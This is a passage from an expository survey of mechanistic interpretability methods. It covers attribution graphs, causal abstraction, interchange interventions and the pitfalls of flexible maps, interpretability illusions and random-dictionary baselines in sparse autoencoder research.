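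Because attention is fixed, each feature's score is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the errors. These contributions are the edges of an *attribution graph*. An algorithm then prunes the graph, typically removing about 90% of the nodes while losing about 20% of the explained behavior. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so an explanation that reaches one can't be traced back any further. For one example prompt, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens rather than from errors, compared with 37% for ordinary transcoders.

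Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, using 30 million features. Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". After the researchers grouped related features by hand, the graph for this prompt had one path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin" and another from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". A third path went directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin", so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

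### Checking the graphs by intervention

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about the original model and test it on that model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features in Haiku weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected "say a capital". Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" instead and left "Texas" nearly unchanged. When the researchers then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features that they had found with a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

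Lindsey and colleagues fixed the groups and labels before running these tests, which makes the results more convincing. But some of the agreement between a graph and an intervention is guaranteed. The experiments hold attention fixed and clamp the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, so a feature's direct effects within that range have to match the graph. Only effects further along the chain test the graph, and the researchers give most weight to changes in the final output.

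The edits also had to be strong, because setting a group of features to zero often had too little effect. The researchers instead set the features to negative multiples of their original values, which no prompt could produce because a feature's value is never negative in ordinary use. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they need such strong edits because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

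They also ran more systematic checks on the 18-layer model. Across 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured the change in later features. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's predictions. They then made the same change in the original model and the corrected replacement model and compared the responses. The responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but they differed more and more over the following layers. The graphs therefore predict effects reasonably well a few layers ahead, but much less well many layers ahead.

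Lindsey and colleagues informally estimate that the method gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. Many failures occur because the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed. When Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. In another failure, on a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why Haiku refused.

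Feature splitting makes a graph harder to read. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature active on all of them. So they group features by hand for each prompt. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a way to automate the grouping, but tests it on only two circuits, both about capitals.

Other researchers have taken up the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for building the graphs on open models, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides one for cross-layer transcoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds attribution graphs for Gemma 3 4B, which processes images as well as text. The paper uses an ordinary transcoder for each layer and still relies on human experts to work out the final circuit.

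### What a circuit establishes

A circuit with high faithfulness is sufficient for a behavior when the rest of the network is set to its average activations. Sufficiency is a weaker claim than causal abstraction, which requires the circuit's parts to match the variables of a high-level model. The earlier network that adds three numbers shows the difference. If we keep its second hidden unit, which carries the total, and ablate the other two, every answer stays correct. With accuracy as the metric, this one-unit circuit has a perfect faithfulness of 1 and a perfect completeness of 0.

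Suppose a researcher wrongly labels the unit "sum of the first two numbers". Both scores would still be perfect, because neither depends on the label. An interchange intervention would reveal the mistake, because it would transfer the total of all three source numbers.

Faithfulness can also hide errors on individual inputs, because it compares averages. Suppose that on two prompts the metric is 2 and 2 for the full model, 4 and 0 for the circuit, and 0 and 0 for the empty circuit. The circuit differs from the full model on each prompt, but both average 2, so the circuit's faithfulness is 1. Interchange intervention accuracy would count each case separately.

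Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that if ablating a circuit changes a behavior, this establishes the effect of that ablation on the prompts tested, but not that the circuit is the only place where the model computes the behavior.

The Dallas experiment comes closer to a test of causal abstraction. It suggests a high-level model in which the city determines the state and the state determines the capital, and swapping the state has the effect this model predicts. A full test would cover many pairs of cities and set the features to their values on the source prompt instead of exaggerated ones. The high-level model might also need another variable for the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Constructive abstraction requires the same group of variables to represent the state on every input, but a "Texas" group put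 together by hand for one prompt may be incomplete on another.

### The case for starting without a hypothesis

Marks and colleagues want to find mechanisms that nobody has proposed yet, so they accept that their method doesn't test a high-level model. In their preprint, they criticize earlier methods, including those based on causal abstraction, for requiring researchers to "begin with the answer".

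The researchers grouped passages of ordinary text by the internal state of Pythia-70M as it predicted the next token, then automatically built circuits for thousands of these groups. The circuit for one group, in which the next word was "to", had two separate mechanisms, although the group looked like a single behavior. One mechanism handled words that "to" can follow directly, as in "asked to", and the other handled cases with an object in between, as in "direct the user to". The researchers assessed these circuits only by inspection and describe better evaluation as an open problem.

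Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only at the end of that line. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" changed the predicted last word, but only when the researchers did it at the line break. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined. An experimenter who tested only the expected high-level model could have rejected it, but would not have learned where Haiku planned the rhyme.

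The researchers still make choices that limit what they can find. The agreement circuits start from pairs of sentences that differ only in the subject's number, so they contain only nodes that respond to number. Attribution graphs include only active features, so they omit any inactive features that a response may depend on. In Haiku, for example, features for well-known people suppress features for being unable to answer. Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", and they expect many future analyses to need such pairs.

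## How much passing a causal test proves

Interchange interventions reveal errors that correlations and circuit scores miss, but a network can pass these tests without working as the high-level model describes. This risk grows when researchers have more freedom to choose the features, because a flexible enough map from the network's activations to the high-level variables can produce the right answers itself.

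### Aligning any network with any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible map can serve as the translation, almost every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as texts and digital images do.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
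3. At every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one coordinate left over in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. The researchers proved that a transformer with random weights almost surely satisfies the second one if it computes with unlimited precision. In a small trained network, they found that no two of 1.28 million inputs produced identical activation vectors.

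The network that adds three digits illustrates the proof. We number its 1,000 inputs and choose a map that gives each activation vector two new coordinates, both equal to the input's number. The first coordinate stands for the running sum. An interchange intervention replaces the first coordinate with the source input's and keeps the second, so the resulting pair identifies both inputs. No ordinary input produces such a mixed pair, so we can map it back to any unused activation vector. We choose one that makes the network output the answer the algorithm predicts.

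Suppose the base is 1, 2, 3 and the source is 4, 5, 7. The running-sum algorithm predicts 9 + 3 = 12, so we choose a map that translates the mixed pair into a vector that makes the network output 12. A rival algorithm that adds the last two numbers first predicts 1 + 12 = 13, and a different map makes the network output 13. Both algorithms pass every test because the map does the addition. The network only has to represent different inputs differently and be able to produce each answer.

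### Passing the test with an untrained network

The theorem doesn't imply that anyone could learn such a map from data. To test whether this is possible, Sutter and colleagues repeated the hierarchical equality experiment with both rotations and reversible neural networks as maps. With rotations, interchange intervention accuracy dropped substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored its variables. This pattern disappeared with reversible networks, which gave nearly perfect accuracy in every layer. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even on networks with random weights.

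They also used indirect object identification, where a model should complete "Alice gave a snack to" with "Bob". Their high-level model had one variable, for whether the giver was the first or second person named earlier. Only the two larger of the four Pythia models they tested learned this task. Yet when the map was a reversible network, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of all four sizes. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it assumes that the network can do the task. The result is possible because a swap between two different inputs creates a mixed state, and the map can send that state to the right answer even if the network's own answers are wrong.

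When the training and test sentences had no names in common, the researchers could no longer align the untrained 410-million-parameter model with the algorithm. The trained model still matched the algorithm perfectly when they used a reversible network as the map, and fairly well when they used a rotation. The map for the untrained model had apparently learned something about particular names.

Some maps were also too hard to learn. For an algorithm that only stores the first shape in the equality task, accuracy stayed near 50% even with reversible networks. The map could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but never exceeded 55% on a training set of 1.28 million, because it was too small to hold the lookup table used in the proof.

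### Restricting the maps, or testing new inputs

One response is to allow only simple maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's learning of the task, whereas an eight-layer reversible network was almost perfectly accurate from the start. This makes rotations look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues admit they can't justify that intuition formally. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect linear representations. Otherwise, researchers have to trade accuracy against complexity, and a similar debate about how powerful probes should be was never settled.

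Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that loose definitions of computation make implementing a computation trivial. They still prefer a permissive definition, because any valid translation gives an experimenter control over the network. In their view, a network may implement an algorithm that does not explain its behavior well.

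Their example is a circuit for hierarchical equality with two intermediate variables. One records whether the first pair matches, and the other already contains the final answer. Neither records whether the second pair matches, but that pair matches exactly when the two variables are equal. A reversible translation therefore turns this circuit into the standard algorithm, which compares each pair separately. Many people would still hesitate to say that the circuit uses that algorithm.

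They propose generalization as the test. A child who solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair should also be able to solve it with shapes and arrows, provided the child can tell "up" from "down". An explanation based on a contrived translation gives no reason to expect this. They cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues in which causal variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on unfamiliar versions of a task.

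The experiment with new names supports this reply because it distinguished the trained model from the untrained one, which the original test could not do. But researchers still have to decide which new inputs a good explanation should cover.

Sparse autoencoders are less exposed to the problem than maps trained on interventions. An SAE's features are fixed before anyone proposes a high-level model, so training can't tailor them to the hypothesis. If a few SAE features pass an interchange test, that is stronger evidence than the same score from a flexible map. Learning a mask over thousands of features restores some of the freedom to fit the hypothesis, although the mask can only select from existing features.

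### Patching a direction the network does not use

Linear maps can mislead too. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued in 2023 that patching a direction can create an "interpretability illusion" by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. Suppose two coordinates of an activation vector are (−1, 0) for a singular subject and (1, 0) for a plural one. Later layers ignore the first coordinate and treat the second as a push toward a plural verb. That push is always zero here, because the network transmits number by some other route. The table shows what happens when an experimenter transfers different parts of the plural vector to the singular sentence:

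| Part transferred | Resulting vector | Push toward a plural verb |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (0 − 1, 0), unchanged | 0 |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | 1 |

Only the diagonal has any effect. It combines one coordinate that differs between the sentences but does nothing, and another that could affect the verb but never varies. DAS trains its directions to produce the predicted output, so it could easily find the diagonal.

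Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024. Their central point, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it, was that a genuine representation can also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. Suppose the two vectors were (−1, −1) and (1, 1) instead, and later layers still read only the second coordinate. The network would then really represent number along the diagonal, even though later layers would ignore half of any edit in that direction. Wu and colleagues also argued that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality.

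An experimenter can tell the two cases apart by checking whether the patch produces a vector that occurs naturally. It does in the second case, but in the first it produces (0, 1), which never occurs naturally. So the reply shows that using an ignored direction isn't a flaw in itself, but not that the edit in the table is a good guide to the network's normal behavior.

*Parasite Features* describes a harder case, where the network uses the direction that controls the output for something else. A model that handles English grammar normally has directions for a subject's gender and for a verb's number. A map that links them can make it seem as if a female subject causes a plural verb, as in "The woman next to the counter are". The paper proves that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction cleanly separates the inputs, another controls the output, and the inputs are clustered tightly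 enough. The two directions can be perpendicular and the concepts unrelated. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations.

The researchers found such a map in Pythia-1B. It was a rotation followed by an invertible linear map on just two coordinates, and it had a strong effect on the verb across layers. Rotations alone had a less consistent effect.

Their second example is less artificial. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark proposes that a model adding two-digit numbers has a variable for carrying the one. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, transferring "no carry" from the source to the base should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations fail to find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map succeeds. When the researchers ablated the two dimensions it had found, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Ablating random pairs of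 dimensions left accuracy at 99.1% on average. So the map could control the answer through dimensions that the model barely needs for addition.

That ablation isn't conclusive, because models can compensate for missing parts. Plotting the two dimensions gave further evidence, since the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. For subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. The model may still have a carry variable elsewhere, perhaps a non-linear one.

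SAE directions should be less prone to these illusions than DAS directions, because SAE training doesn't reward effects on the output. A dictionary is also unlikely to contain a purely dormant direction, since a feature pointing where the activations never vary would only add reconstruction error. But an SAE feature can still detect one concept and produce another. Sutter, Yao and colleagues speculate that an SAE might also merge a direction that separates inputs with one that steers the output, much as absorption merges two concepts. A successful steering experiment wouldn't reveal this, so the experimenter would also have to check that the network uses the feature for the same purpose when the feature isn't edited.

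### Random networks and random dictionaries

Another way to check a test is to apply it where there should be little to find. Thomas Heap and colleagues did this in 2025 by training SAEs on transformers with random weights. Joshi and colleagues cite the study as evidence that automatic interpretability scores, which rate written descriptions of features, can be high even for random structure.

SAEs can score highly on a random transformer because its activations still differ between texts and so contain plenty of information about them. An SAE may find directions that track particular words even though the network has learned nothing about those words. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled a model's weights, many of the resulting features were active on a single token, which makes them very easy to describe. A good description therefore doesn't establish that a feature reflects something the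 model learned.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact but left part of the SAE random. One version froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder. Replacing the model's activations with these SAEs' reconstructions changed its predictions only modestly more than using fully trained SAEs, as measured by both prediction loss and KL divergence from the model's normal predictions. A third version, which allowed small adjustments to the decoder directions, closely matched ordinary ReLU SAEs on these measures and sometimes beat them.

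Tests of concept detection didn't distinguish frozen dictionaries from trained ones much better. When probes could use five features, the frozen versions scored 3 to 8% below trained SAEs. The version with a frozen encoder also came fairly close to trained SAEs on RAVEL.

A score that is nearly as high for random directions can't establish that a dictionary contains the network's real parts. Training the whole SAE still seems to achieve something, because fully trained SAEs had a real advantage on RAVEL. A partly frozen SAE also gets some training, and its trained half can learn to make good use of the random half.

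### Which evidence supports which claim

Joshi and colleagues trace many of these problems to claims that go beyond the evidence. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions, which run from associations, to the effects of interventions, to what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at the next.

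Refusals of harmful requests illustrate the levels. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse, then refusal is decodable there. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then the intervention works under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the layer contains *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work on new jailbreaks. The highest level concerns which change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it answered.

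Training an SAE shows only that its dictionary can sparsely reconstruct the training data, not that its features are the unique set of concepts in the model. A label that predicts when a feature is active on new text is also only associational evidence, although people often read it as a description of what the feature means or does.

The highest level is in one respect easier to reach when studying neural networks than when studying people, because an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with any edit, but it is harder to know what the edit means. Joshi and colleagues stress identifiability, which is whether the evidence rules out other answers. For example, sparse shift autoencoders learn from pairs of texts, and a theorem guarantees that they recover the concepts that vary between the texts, apart from order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the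 method can't recover them separately. Intervening on the resulting feature would change both, and a successful intervention wouldn't reveal that the feature combines two concepts.

### Finding the inputs for which an abstraction holds

An intermediate interchange score, such as 78%, could mean that the high-level model is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right for most inputs and useless for the rest. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) develops a way to tell these cases apart.

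The method starts with inputs that the network handles correctly and runs interchange interventions on every pair. Two inputs are linked if swapping the proposed feature between them gives the predicted result in both directions. An algorithm searches for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked, and a classifier is then trained to predict which new inputs belong to the group. SAE features are one possible set of inputs to this classifier.

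The first test used GPT-2 small, which the researchers had trained to evaluate "(A and B) or C". One location seemed to carry the final answer, with an interchange accuracy of about 78%. The method split the inputs by whether "A and B" was true. When it was false, the answer depended only on C, so a feature that carried only C could be mistaken for the answer. The researchers added "A and B" to the high-level model as a separate variable and repeated the process. This recovered the whole formula and ruled out the possibility that GPT-2 computed the equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)" instead.

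In another test, Gemma 2 2B read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and had to answer who filled a particular container. The hypothesis was that the model looks up the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of the pairs were linked overall, but the hypothesis worked well for statements near the beginning and end of the list. Inputs selected by a classifier that used only the statement's position had an interchange accuracy of 90%. A classifier that used SAE features raised this to 98%, so the features contained information beyond position about where the hypothesis holds.

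The third test used RAVEL's facts about cities with Llama 3.1 8B. Multi-task DAS had learned a set of directions for a city's language, but their interchange accuracy was only 14.3%. The method found one group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, with an accuracy of about 98% in each. These scores are weak evidence of a language variable. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so directions with no effect would also pass.

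A classifier using SAE features predicted a city's group with 90% accuracy, but the descriptions of its most important features were only loosely related to the languages. Li and colleagues learned more from looking at the cities in each group. In all three tests, the SAE features helped predict where an abstraction would hold. But the researchers did not intervene on the features, so the results don't show whether they are separate causal parts.
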